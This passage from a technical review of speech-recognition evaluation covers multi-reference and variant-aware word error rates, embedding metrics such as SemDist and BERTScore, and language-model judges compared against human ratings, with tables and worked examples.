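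Ali, Nakov and colleagues (2017), in *WERd*, had five native speakers transcribe two hours of Egyptian Arabic broadcasts. Egyptian Arabic has no standard spelling. "He was not", for instance, has at least four common spellings, and the transcribers could spell as they liked. A recogniser built for a 2016 competition had a WER of 46.2% against the reference that linguistically trained Egyptians considered best, and between 42.9% and 48.9% against the others. Against all five together, its WER was 25.3%. The extra references allowed for different spellings, for names such as "BBC" in either Arabic or Latin letters, and for fillers that some transcribers had left out.

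Five transcripts are expensive, so Ali and colleagues also looked for spelling variants in half a billion tweets. They collected stretches of one to four words that appeared between the same neighbouring words and paired those with similar spelling, which gave 11 million pairs. Their metric, WERd, accepts a hypothesis wording if it is paired with the reference wording. WERd was 34.3% with the best reference.

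The spellings mined from tweets account for about 3 of the 12 points in the drop from 46.2% to 34.3%. WERd builds on a scoring program for machine translation, and that program gave 37.4% before Ali and colleagues added any variants. They don't explain the other 9 points, which may come from differences in how the two programs prepare or align the text.

The recogniser's output matched 865 of the mined pairs, and a manual check found that 8% of these matches were wrong, so WERd did not count about 70 real errors. Ali and colleagues measured the correlation of WERd with WER (0.47) and with the five-reference score (0.39), but not with human ratings.

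### Combining a verbatim and a tidied transcript

A program can merge several references into a graph and match the hypothesis to the best-fitting branch at each point, rather than choosing one whole reference. Suppose one transcriber wrote "it cost two hundred quid" and another wrote "it cost £200". A graph that branches at every word also accepts "it cost £200 hundred quid", which nobody would write. Branching once for the whole phrase avoids this, because the graph then accepts only the two originals.

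McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) chose whole phrases for this reason in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*. But the output for a long recording can still match the first transcriber in one sentence and the second in the next, so the score is never higher than it would be against the better single reference, and is usually lower.

Researchers at the transcription company Rev ordered two human transcripts of each recording from the company. One was verbatim, with fillers and false starts, and the other was lightly tidied for readability. On 16 hours of podcasts, OpenAI's recogniser had a WER of 11.2% against the verbatim transcript. Removing fillers and applying Whisper's normalisation rules lowered it to 10.3%, and removing repetitions and phrases such as "you know" lowered it to 9.2%. With both transcripts as references, it was 5.5%.

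The results for ten hours of company earnings calls show why this matters for comparing systems:

| Recogniser | Verbatim | Tidied | Both references | Stretches where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Rev, verbatim setting | 7.7% | 14.6% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Rev, tidied setting | 14.1% | 5.4% | 5.3% | 4.6% |

The Rev setting with the matching style ranks first and OpenAI second when the output is scored against either transcript alone. OpenAI ranks first when both transcripts are used. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's recogniser is better at reproducing each style and OpenAI's is better at capturing the content.

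The last column leaves out every phrase that the two transcribers transcribed differently, so neither style has an advantage. But transcribers also differ where speech is hard to make out, so this score probably covers easier audio than the recordings as a whole. A user who needs a verbatim record also can't use it to choose a recogniser.

In one case in the study, adding a reference raised the score, which shouldn't happen. Nvidia's Canary had a WER of 8.3% against the tidied earnings calls but 15.7% against both transcripts. Canary had hallucinated heavily in one file, and the alignment program, which takes shortcuts to save time, failed to find the best path. McNamara and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their study can't show whether listeners would also put OpenAI first.

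### Lists of acceptable spellings

Lists of variants are cheaper to produce than whole extra transcripts, and they limit what counts as correct. For Japanese, Karita and colleagues start from one reference and build a graph of respellings in three stages. A text-processing system first adds the kana for each kanji word. A translation model then suggests kanji for words in kana, using the rest of the sentence to pick the right meaning. Finally, a dictionary of about 54,200 groups of interchangeable spellings supplies the remaining respellings. On voice searches, the added kana account for 1.9 points of the 2.4-point fall in CER.

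Karita and colleagues' raters accepted more than 95% of the variants they checked, all of which the scorer had actually used to match the recogniser's output. They considered 16% to be very good or better than the original spelling. If wrong variants remove as many errors as valid ones, only about 0.1 points of the 2.5-point drop in error rate on YouTube videos was undeserved. This is good evidence that the lenient score rarely excuses real mistakes. The researchers didn't collect ratings of whole transcripts, so the study doesn't show how closely the score follows them.

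Guha, Ambavat and colleagues (2023) used a similar check in *Unsupervised Language-agnostic WER Standardization*. Their program automatically finds spelling and word-division variants, and it lowered WER by an average of 13.28% across four languages. People judged the pairs of variants, not the transcripts.

For 22 Indian languages, Bhogale and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to list possible variants of the words in each reference, and 61 native-speaking transcribers then corrected the lists. This took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as writing a new transcript. Their metric, orthographically-informed WER (OIWER), scores the output against whichever listed variants give the fewest errors. *Voice of India* (2026), a large benchmark of Indian speech, has since adopted it.

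Bhogale and colleagues compared OIWER with what they call perceived WER, which counts the words that their transcribers changed when correcting the recogniser's output. From the gaps they report, ordinary WER was on average about 13 points above perceived WER. A version of Guha and colleagues' method was about 12 points above it, and OIWER was 6.9 points above, which is about half the gap for ordinary WER. They attribute the remaining gap to audio that fits more than one transcript. Part of it could also come from the correctors, who may accept a doubtful word because it is already on the screen.

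This is closer to a test against human judgment than most variant-aware metrics have had, but it compares only the averages for each language. OIWER could have the right average and still rank individual transcripts no better than WER does.

For the later *Vimarsha* benchmark, Bhogale and colleagues took candidate spellings from the output of several recognisers, because a language model may invent spellings that nobody uses. Annotators then approved, removed or added spellings. A new recogniser with unusual but valid spellings could be at a disadvantage, since its output didn't contribute to the lists. Bhogale and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

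### Two scripts in one sentence

When speakers mix languages, a transcriber often has to choose a script for each borrowed word. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) gives a Persian example in which a correct transcript had a WER of 30.8% purely because of how it transliterated foreign words.

The usual remedy is to convert both texts to one script before scoring. Hamed and colleagues tested how well different metrics correlated with the amount of correction people made to transcripts of Arabic–English conversations. The metrics that correlated best were calculated after transliterating the texts and then unifying variant Arabic letters. Even after annotators had corrected the transcripts to a standard they accepted, the average WER against the original references was 43.8%. Different annotators' corrections of the same transcript also differed from each other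 by an average of 17.4%.

Converting transcripts to a common script can introduce errors. Hamed and colleagues warn that it can make words from two languages identical when they sound the same but have different meanings. *SN-WER* (2026), which uses conversion for Indian languages, measures this risk and recommends reporting the converted score only alongside WER and CER. The unconverted scores are still needed because a caption in the wrong script is no use to a viewer who can't read it.

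*When Multiple Scripts Matter* (2026), on clinical speech, allows alternatives only for certain tagged terms, which its references list in two script forms. For each term, the program searches the next 50 characters of the hypothesis and keeps the form with fewer character errors.

### Options and unclear stretches in one reference

Sedukhin and Kostin (2026), in *asr_eval*, let annotators write the alternatives directly into the reference. Curly brackets hold options separated by a vertical line, a single item in brackets is optional, and an asterisk in angle brackets stands for speech that the annotator couldn't make out. Suppose someone says "well I'm twenty minutes late" and then mumbles something:

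`{well} {I'm|I am} {twenty|20} minutes late <*>`

If the recogniser writes "I am 20 minutes early see you", the alignment is:

| Reference | Hypothesis | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| optional "well" | (nothing) | 0 |
| "I'm" or "I am" | I am | 0 |
| "twenty" or "20" | 20 | 0 |
| minutes | minutes | 0 |
| late | early | 1 |
| unclear speech | see you | 0 |

That leaves one error, "early" for "late", which is the only mistake that matters. The WER is 20% if the denominator is the five words on the matched path. Against the plain reference "well I'm twenty minutes late", the same hypothesis has six errors against five reference words, a WER of 120%.

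The program finds this alignment with the same kind of table as ordinary edit distance, but from each cell it can also skip an optional word or jump from one option to the end of its block. Extra words at an unclear stretch don't count as errors. If several alignments tie for the fewest errors, the program picks the one with the most matching words, then the one with the fewest wrong characters.

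The symbol for unclear speech can hide serious errors. If the recogniser had invented "cancel the meeting" in place of "see you", the score would be the same. Sedukhin and Kostin discourage using the symbol when the annotator knows what the speaker said. They also count any run of more than four inserted words as four errors, because they expect a word repeated 100 times to bother readers less than 100 separate mistakes. They acknowledge that long insertions which don't repeat are more harmful, but the rule counts those as four errors too.

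Sedukhin and Kostin also tested whether the extra annotation changes conclusions about which model is better. They fine-tuned Whisper medium on a Russian collection of voice messages, and re-annotated 500 of its test recordings with options and unclear stretches. After 800 training steps, WER had improved by about 3% on the original references, whichever normaliser they used, but hadn't improved on the new ones. They conclude that the model had learned the collection's spelling conventions, including its spelling of a common swear word, and was no better at recognising speech.

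The new references also exempt unclear speech, where training on similar recordings might have helped most, so they could have hidden some real progress. Ratings of the output before and after fine-tuning would show which references were right, but Sedukhin and Kostin didn't collect any.

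## Do embedding metrics and language model judges match people better?

The best embedding metrics and language model judges match people better than character error rate (CER) does. When all the French raters in HATS preferred the same transcript, the best embedding metric agreed with them 90% of the time and the best language model judge 94%. CER agreed 85.5% of the time, with half credit for ties. But most of the embedding models that researchers have tried on this data did worse than CER, and so did half of the judges.

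### SemDist, BERTScore and Aligned Semantic Distance

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that depend on the token and its context. Embedding metrics compare the embeddings of the reference and the hypothesis, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

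SemDist first reduces each text to one vector, typically the mean of its token embeddings, and then calculates

$$\text{SemDist}=1-\frac{e_{\text{ref}}\cdot e_{\text{hyp}}}{\lVert e_{\text{ref}}\rVert\,\lVert e_{\text{hyp}}\rVert}$$

Kim and colleagues multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. In their alarm example, "set a alarm for 7 am" has a SemDist of 0.7 and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" has 38.0. Both have a WER of 16.7%, and the second has the better BLEU score.

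BERTScore, which comes from the evaluation of generated text, keeps the tokens separate. Each hypothesis token h is paired with the reference token r most similar to it, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Doing the same from the reference side gives the recall R:

$$P=\frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{j}\max_i\cos(r_i,h_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_j\cos(r_i,h_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

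As an example with invented similarities, suppose the reference is "call mum" and the hypothesis is "call my mum". If the two versions of "call" have a similarity of 0.98, the two versions of "mum" 0.96, and "my" is at best 0.50 similar to anything in the reference, then P is 0.81, R is 0.97 and F<sub>1</sub> is 0.88. The extra word lowers precision but not recall. One of Kim and colleagues' versions of SemDist is 1 − F<sub>1</sub>, so the two names overlap.

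Aligned Semantic Distance uses the same kind of table as edit distance, but the penalty for matching two tokens is the distance between their embeddings instead of 0 or 1. The score is the lowest total penalty along any path through the table, divided by the number of reference tokens. Aligned Semantic Distance was designed to avoid a weakness of SemDist, whose values depend on sentence length because it averages all the tokens. Unlike BERTScore, this metric matches the tokens in order.

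### Correlations with ratings

Kim and colleagues tried four versions of SemDist on their large set of judgments from Meta. RoBERTa and XLM are language models. XLM's sentence token is trained to represent the whole text. The last column shows how well each metric predicted failures to recognise a speaker's intent, across 10,000 voice commands.

| Metric | Ratings | Choices between two | Intent failures |
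|---|---|---|---|
| CER | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| WER | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| SemDist, RoBERTa, mean of tokens | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| SemDist, XLM, mean of tokens | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| SemDist, XLM, sentence token | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SemDist, XLM, tokens matched as in BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

All four versions matched the ratings better than WER did. A linear regression on SemDist explained 35% of the variation in ratings, compared with 12% for WER. Adding WER to SemDist raised the share explained only to 36%. The advantage over WER is much smaller for predicting intent failures, where the RoBERTa version has none. Kim and colleagues publish no figure for agreement between raters, so it is unclear how much of the 65% that SemDist left unexplained any metric could have predicted.

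They acknowledge that SemDist values are harder to interpret than WER, and suggest as a guide that people find transcripts with a SemDist of about 50 good enough and those above 200 nonsensical. By that standard, "cancel an alarm for 7 am", at 38.0, would be good enough. But a transcript of a 16-word sentence scored 303 because the recogniser wrote "birth one by one" for "but one by one", although many readers would guess the right word. SemDist can therefore rank transcripts better than WER does and still be a poor basis for a pass mark.

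In the Norwegian survey by Rugayan and colleagues, Aligned Semantic Distance correlated more closely with the scores than WER did:

| Metric | Correlation with scores |
|---|---|
| WER | −0.604 |
| Aligned Semantic Distance, Norwegian model | −0.646 |
| Aligned Semantic Distance, multilingual model | −0.683 |
| The same, middle layers only | −0.698 |

The gain is modest, and with only 30 transcripts it could be partly chance. Surprisingly, the multilingual model did better than the Norwegian one. Rugayan and colleagues think this may be because the multilingual model splits words into smaller pieces, which narrows the range of its scores. Their classifier predicted the exact score 41% of the time with the multilingual version, up from 36% with WER, but it still misclassified about half of the "Poor" transcripts as "Good".

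### French transcripts in pairs

A language model judge reads the texts and outputs a verdict. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 1,000 hypothesis pairs in HATS. They told each model that the reference is an exact transcription and that both hypotheses contain errors. They then asked it to give its reasoning and finish with "A" or "B", or with a lower-case letter if it was undecided.

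The prompt also includes one solved example. Roughly translated, its reference is "it's to him self", hypothesis A is "are to him self" and hypothesis B is "it's uh to him-self". The answer given is B, because an "uh" is easier to tolerate than A's grammatical error. The judges therefore had a hint about how to weigh errors, whereas the human raters had minimal instructions.

The table shows how often the metrics and some of the judges chose the transcript that most people preferred. CamemBERT is a French language model, and Sentence-CamemBERT is a version trained to represent whole sentences.

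| Metric or judge | All raters agree | At least 70% agree | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, half credit for ties | 74.5% | 67% | 63% |
| CER, half credit for ties | 85.5% | 74.5% | 71% |
| BERTScore, CamemBERT-large | 80% | 68% | 65% |
| SemDist, Sentence-CamemBERT-large | 90% | 78% | 73% |
| Judge: GPT-4.1 | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Judge: Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 83% | 78% |
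| Judge: Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 78% | 73% |
| Judge: Qwen3-8B | 80% | 74% | 72% |
| Judge: Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 47% | 47% |

Bañeras-Roux and colleagues compare language model judges with WER's strict score of 63% on unanimous pairs. Giving half credit for ties is fairer, because embedding metrics almost never tie. This reduces the lead of the best SemDist version over CER to 4.5 points on unanimous pairs and 2 points on all pairs, and BERTScore falls behind CER.

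The figures also imply that GPT-4.1 matched the majority on about 70% of the 629 pairs where raters disagreed, compared with 63% for the best SemDist and 62% for CER. So SemDist's advantage over CER comes almost entirely from pairs where raters agreed, while GPT-4.1 also does better where they disagreed. GPT-4.1's 6-point lead over SemDist across all 1,000 pairs is too large to be chance.

People disagreed about many of the pairs too, so GPT-4.1's drop from 94% to 79% doesn't mean it fails on ordinary transcripts. Two French raters made the same choice about 73% of the time, and even a perfect metric would match a single rater on at most 84% of pairs. An additional person would therefore agree with the majority on between 73% and 84% of pairs, and GPT-4.1's 79% is in the middle of that range.

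Two features of the data may favor the language model judges. The French team chose many of the pairs because metrics disagreed on them, which lowers those metrics' scores but not the judges'. HATS has also been public since 2023, so newer models could have been trained on it.

Larger models weren't always better judges. Qwen3-8B beat the much larger Gemma 3 27B, which matched only 72% of the unanimous choices. Qwen3-0.6B did no better than chance. Qwen3.5-35B came within two points of GPT-4.1, and its weights are openly available, so researchers can keep a fixed copy and reproduce their scores later. They couldn't do that with a commercial model once the company had changed or withdrawn it.

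### Model, layer and pooling

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces its own embeddings. Someone using SemDist has to choose a model, a layer and a method of pooling, which combines the token embeddings into one vector. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, compared these choices for 24 models. These are some of the results on unanimous pairs, using the last layer:

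| Model | Last token only | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 77% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88% | 89% |
| CamemBERT-large | 74% | 82% |
| Sentence-CamemBERT-large | 89% | 90% |
| Average of all 24 models | 74% | 80% |

When SemDist used the mean of all tokens, only four of the 24 models beat CER's 85.5%, and all four were trained specifically to represent sentences. A developer who calculated SemDist with a well-known language model would probably get a metric that matches people less well than CER.

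The last token's embedding does badly in ordinary generative models because they learn to use it mainly to predict the next token. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues argue that it therefore holds little information about the sentence as a whole. The specialised Qwen models learned to use it to summarise the text, which explains why they score 88% with it.

The best layer is the last one for some models and a middle one for others, so finding a good setting requires testing against human judgments.

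A language model that works well as a judge doesn't necessarily produce good embeddings. Qwen3.5-35B matches 92% of unanimous choices as a judge, but only 68% when SemDist uses its embeddings. Qwen3-1.7B matches 59% as a judge and 83% with SemDist.

SemDist values computed with different models, layers or pooling methods are not comparable, so a value means little unless the researchers state all three. The best setting varies by language. Sentence-CamemBERT is a French model, and for the English HATS-en data the best choice was Bloom-3b, a multilingual generative model.

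### A near tie with CER in English

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar search on HATS-en. SemDist with Bloom-3b matched human choices significantly better than WER (p = 5.87 × 10<sup>−15</sup>), but not significantly better than CER (p = 0.243). Both p-values come from McNemar's exact test, and only one set of counts is consistent with both. In that set, SemDist matched 423 of the 481 unanimous choices (87.9%) and CER matched 415 (86.3%). SemDist alone was right on 22 pairs, and CER alone was right on 14.

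Even that small lead probably overstates SemDist's advantage. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of model, layer and pooling, then compared the best one with CER on the same pairs they had used to choose it. This favours SemDist, because CER has no such settings to adjust. If they counted ties as failures, giving half credit for ties would raise CER to perhaps 91%, which would put it ahead.

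On all 1,000 pairs, including those with split votes, SemDist's lead came closer to significance (p = 0.052). The best BERTScore setting did no better than CER. Sharma and colleagues did not test any language model judges, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1's advantage in French extends to English.

### Judges that grade one transcript

Comparing two transcripts can show which is better, but a developer may also want to know whether a given transcript is good enough. LATTEScore (2024) is an early attempt to judge this with a language model. *LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025) describes it as a metric for impaired speech that classifies each transcript by whether it preserves the meaning.

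Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of yes-or-no decision in *Interactive ASR*. Their semantic error rate is the share of transcripts that the judge, Qwen3-32B, labels as different in meaning from the reference. They prompt it to focus on the main intent and important names, and to ignore fillers and punctuation.

To test the judge, 23 lay annotators and 5 experts labelled 120 transcripts in English, Mandarin and a mixture of the two. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.83 with the average human label, compared with 0.81 for an individual expert's. That difference is negligible with 120 transcripts, so the judge matched the average label about as well as one expert did.

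Wang and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge's own first verdicts were split equally between "same meaning" and "different meaning", which makes both the task and the result unusual. An equal split can raise the correlation between the judge and a person without the judge being more reliable. Suppose a person agrees with 90% of the judge's verdicts of each kind. The correlation is 0.80 with an equal split, but 0.69 if only 15% of the verdicts are "different meaning", which is roughly the share on the English test set.

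A longer version of the study, *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, tries to make the judge more stable. In each round, the judge compares the two texts in both orders, and the round counts as "same meaning" only if the judge gives that answer both times. The majority of three rounds decides. The correlation with human judgments was 0.854 for a single round and 0.863 for three, and more rounds didn't help. On each of the three test sets, the correlation varied between repeated runs by 0.025 to 0.029, so the 0.009 gain from voting is small compared with this noise.

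In both versions, Qwen3-32B corrects the transcripts and then judges the improvement. The human check covers only the recogniser's initial output, so it can't show whether the model rates its own corrections too highly.

Gu and colleagues ask a more detailed question with SMART, a method that breaks a transcript into short segments and decides whether each mismatch changes the meaning. They prompt the judge to describe how the meaning changed and to assess whether a reader could recover the original from the context, which includes the ten sentences before and after. Fixed rules, rather than the judge, then turn those answers into a label.

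Five annotators labelled 300 mismatched segments from Mandarin lessons and 300 from English talks, and the majority decided. F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of flagged errors that were serious and the share of serious errors that were flagged, was:

| Method | Flagged errors that were serious | Serious errors flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 21% | 91% | 0.331 |
| Judge in the style of Wang and colleagues | 30% | 96% | 0.440 |
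| Judge asked directly | 76% | 73% | 0.745 |
| SMART without context | 82% | 82% | 0.822 |
| SMART | 86% | 83% | 0.843 |

All the judges here used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The structured questions helped much more than the surrounding sentences did. The judge in the style of Wang and colleagues found almost every serious error, but about 70% of the errors it flagged were harmless. It was designed for whole sentences, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier correlation of 0.83, but it shows that a judge tested on one task may be unreliable on another.

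BERTScore's F1 of 0.331 is harder to explain. Gu and colleagues say that about 30% of the segments were serious errors and that they used the BERTScore cut-off with the highest F1. But flagging every segment would give an F1 of about 0.46, so their cut-off can't be the best one. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against BERTScore.

SMART also worked with other judges. Its F1 was 0.774 with GPT-4.1 and only slightly higher with the newer GPT-5.5 (0.795) and GPT-5.6-Luna (0.792). All three scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model Gu and colleagues used for their main experiments.

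### Languages with less text to learn from

Language model judges may be less reliable in languages that appear rarely in their training data. In *WAXAL*, a collection of speech in 27 African languages, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade from 0 to 1 how well transcripts in 19 of the languages preserved the meaning. Native speakers then graded 50 transcripts in Akan and 49 in Amharic on the same scale. Their grades correlated with Gemini's at 0.74 in Akan, 0.68 in Amharic and 0.71 overall.

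The judge's grades were too high by 0.03 on average, but a typical individual grade was off by 0.14, so its averages are more reliable than its grades for single transcripts. With 99 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is about 0.60 to 0.80. The other 17 languages remain unchecked.

The grades also depend on the scale. Diack and colleagues ran a second version in which the judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. One Akan transcript, whose only noted error was a singular pronoun in place of a plural one, scored 0.5 on this three-point scale and 0.85 on the continuous one. For the same judge and transcripts, the average across all the languages was 0.667 on the three-point scale and 0.744 on the continuous one.

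### When people and the judge follow the same rules

Parulekar and Jyothi's LASER has the judge list the errors and assign each one a penalty:

| Penalty | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | Number formats, abbreviations, joined or split words, alternative spellings, names with slightly different spellings, slang |
| 0.5 | One-letter spelling mistakes that sound similar, small errors of gender, tense or number |
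| 1 | Wrong, missing or extra words, and spelling or word order that changes the meaning |

$$\text{LASER}=1-\frac{\text{total penalty}}{\text{number of reference words}}$$

LASER is essentially a WER in which a language model judge gives each error one of three weights. Suppose the correct transcript is "set an alarm for 7 am." If "a" for "an" counts as a small grammatical error, "set a alarm for 7 am" scores 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92, and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. LASER ranks the two correctly, but it gives "cancel" the same penalty as any other wrong word.

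On 172 Hindi sentences, LASER scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.94 with human scores, apparently the best result of all. But the annotators had the same rules and examples as Gemini. They listed errors by category, and the researchers calculated the human scores from those lists. The correlation shows that Gemini can apply the rules much as a person would, but not that the rules reflect how readers feel about a transcript, since nobody asked the annotators for an overall opinion.

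The prompt with Hindi examples also worked in Marathi, and somewhat less well in Kannada and Malayalam. On 80 English sentences, LASER's advantage over WER was much smaller, which Parulekar and Jyothi attribute to English having fewer harmless variations. They also report that the judge sometimes treats the same ambiguous word differently between runs, especially in languages with less training data. Because using a large commercial model is expensive, they trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 950 word pairs. It chose the right category for 89% of new pairs, but for only six of the nine that called for a minor penalty.

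In their comparison of generative and encoder models, Bañeras-Roux and colleagues asked language model judges to label single French transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible. HATS has no human labels of this kind, so they compared the judges' labels with another metric, SemDist. The rank correlation was −0.66 for GPT-4.1, with considerable overlap between "useful" and "bad". This test can't show whether the judge or SemDist is right when they disagree about a transcript.

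### A combined metric for dysarthric speech

Embedding metrics can miss contradictions. Phukon and colleagues found that BERTScore gives "The project deadline is flexible" a score of 0.874 against the reference "The project deadline is not flexible". The sentences share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings are similar.

Their remedy is to add a model trained for natural language inference, which estimates whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their score for dysarthric speech combines three parts:

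$$0.40\,S_{\text{NLI}}+0.28\,S_{\text{BERTScore}}+0.32\,S_{\text{sound}}$$

S<sub>NLI</sub> is the estimated probability that the reference and the hypothesis imply each other. S<sub>sound</sub> measures how similar the two texts sound, which gives credit for misspellings a reader could decode. In the deadline example, the inference model should give a probability near zero, which would lower the transcript's score by up to 0.40.

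Six people rated the same 100 transcripts from 1 to 5, and the combined score correlated at 0.890 with their average rating. Phukon and colleagues set the score's weights by regression on those same ratings. To guard against overfitting, they repeatedly fitted the weights on 80 transcripts and tested them on the other 20.

Pairs of raters correlated at 0.78 to 0.93. A metric could therefore correlate with the average of six such raters at up to about 0.98, so even this metric leaves some real variation unexplained. The metric's correlation is high partly because dysarthric speech produces both perfect transcripts and very bad ones, and that wide range raises the correlation. The weights may not suit other kinds of speech, where errors are less often phonetic.

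### Turning severity back into a count

Converting an embedding metric into a number of errors can make it easier to interpret. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues do this with their minED (minimum edit distance) metric, which counts the corrections a transcript needs to reach an acceptable SemDist score.

Suppose the reference is "she sold the old piano" and the recogniser wrote "she told an old piano". The transcript has two word errors, which gives four versions: the uncorrected transcript, two with one correction each, and one with both. If correcting only "told" brings SemDist below the threshold, minED is 1, because the wrong article is tolerable. With n errors there are 2<sup>n</sup> versions, so a transcript with five errors can require 32 calculations.

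The result is easy to understand but matches people's choices much less often than SemDist alone. SemDist matched 88.8% of the unanimous choices in this version of HATS, against 67.9% for word corrections and 79.4% for character corrections. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues conclude that people seem to respond to how severe the errors are rather than how many serious ones there are.

Ties may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. If one transcript turns "sold" into "told" and another turns it into "burned", both may need one correction, so minED gives them the same score, while SemDist would usually rate one of them worse. When the threshold is so lenient that most transcripts need no correction, many of them tie, and agreement falls to 30.9%, well below what guessing would achieve. The loss is smaller for character corrections, which fits this explanation because counting characters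 allows finer distinctions than counting words.

Correcting a single error also sometimes makes a transcript worse. If the reference has "state-of-the-art" as one word and the hypothesis has it as four, correcting only the first word produces "state-of-the-art of the art".

Even so, a developer could use minED to help find serious errors, and SemDist to compare transcripts. Correcting nouns, names and verbs improved SemDist most, while correcting conjunctions and pronouns changed it little.

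### Little testing on fluency

Nearly all of this evidence concerns meaning, or meaning and fluency together. Sharma and colleagues' raters made a single choice based on meaning, fluency and ease of understanding. The Norwegian scale combines how understandable a transcript is with how closely its meaning matches the reference. Wang and colleagues' judge and the WAXAL judge grade only meaning.

SemDist may be a poor measure of fluency. "Set a alarm for 7 am" is ungrammatical, but its SemDist of 0.7 is almost the same as a perfect transcript's. Kim and colleagues regard this as a strength, and it is one for a voice assistant, but a subtitle publisher would want a metric that penalizes the mistake.

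A language model judge could score meaning and fluency separately, as people did for the Betthupferl stories. The human ratings of those stories would be a good test of both embedding metrics and language model judges. Because the human scores for meaning and fluency correlate at 0.73, a metric that followed only meaning would still appear to follow fluency fairly well. The useful test sentences would be those where the two human scores differ, such as fluent German that says the wrong thing.

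## Do error rates show which system people prefer and whether a transcript is usable?

On a large test set, word error rate (WER) usually distinguishes a much better recogniser from a much worse one, because random errors in the scores average out. It is unreliable when two systems are close or produce transcripts in different styles, and there is no single WER at which transcripts become usable.

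### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose recogniser A really gets 10% of words wrong and recogniser B gets 12% wrong. Both also write some valid alternatives, such as "20" for "twenty", which add 4 points to each WER. The scores are then 14% and 16%. The gap varies widely from sentence to sentence, say with a standard deviation of 20 points, so its average over n independent sentences has a standard error of 20/√n. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the chance that A gets the lower WER is

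$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{20/\sqrt n}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets.

Now suppose B's style matches the references and A's doesn't, so valid alternatives add 6 points to A's error rate and only 2 to B's. The scores become 16% for A and 14% for B, although A still makes fewer real errors.

| Sentences in the test | A gets the lower WER, equal penalties | A gets the lower WER, unequal penalties |
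|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 100 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

On one sentence, WER is little better than chance in either case. On 1,000 sentences, it is almost always right in the first case. In the second, it is almost always wrong, and the larger test set only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) measured this effect in machine translation, using 1,324 pairs of systems from 2016 to 2019. BLEU and human raters ranked the two systems differently in 14.1% of pairs. Wei and Jia estimate that BLEU would still be wrong on 12.7% with unlimited test data and perfectly reliable human scores. For translation edit rate, which counts edits much as WER does, the figures were 18.4% and 17.3%. Nearly all the mistakes therefore came from bias, which averaging can't remove. Even so, BLEU ordered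 about 86% of system pairs correctly, while a metric that correlates with sentence ratings at 0.5, as BLEU roughly does in Betthupferl, orders only about 67% of sentence pairs correctly.

### Rankings of recognisers

WER and character error rate (CER) can rank systems differently. In Sharma and colleagues' LibriSpeech results, CRDNN-RNNLM has a slightly lower WER than the Wav2vec 2.0 system (3.10% against 3.28%), but its CER is 30% higher. The WER gap is only about 95 words across 2,620 recordings, so it could easily change on another test set.

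People's choices between single transcripts matched CER more often than WER, so they might prefer the Wav2vec system. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often people chose each system, but anyone could count this from their public data, which show which recogniser produced each transcript. Four systems make six pairs, so if the 1,000 comparisons were spread evenly, about 170 would involve these two systems. One would have to win about 58% of those to stand out from chance.

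Blaschke and colleagues found that WER, CER and BLEU all ranked Whisper large-v3 first among 14 models in Betthupferl. This held for Standard German recordings and for dialect recordings, whether they scored the dialect output against Standard German or against dialect spelling. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three metrics compare the output with the same reference and can share its biases. People rated only Whisper large-v3's output. However, an annotator judged four of the same models in the separate test on voice assistant requests, and Whisper large-v3 also kept the meaning most often there.

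Scoring against dialect spelling instead of Standard German still narrows Whisper's lead. The larger XLS-R model had a CER of 26% against dialect spelling and 33% against Standard German, while Whisper's output was nearly always closer to Standard German.

A metric can also rank two systems in the wrong order even when the difference between them is large. CER did this for two recognisers of Arabic–English speech, probably because the texts mixed scripts.

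The ranking of systems also depends on the choice of recordings. *FFASR* (2026), a leaderboard for speech recorded at a distance from the microphone, averages WER over close-up speech and three levels of background noise. It warns that averaging over a different set of conditions would generally change the order of the systems. If one system had a WER of 4% in quiet and 30% in noise, and another had 6% and 26%, the second would have the lower simple average, but the first would be better for someone who records only in quiet rooms.

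### Comparing languages

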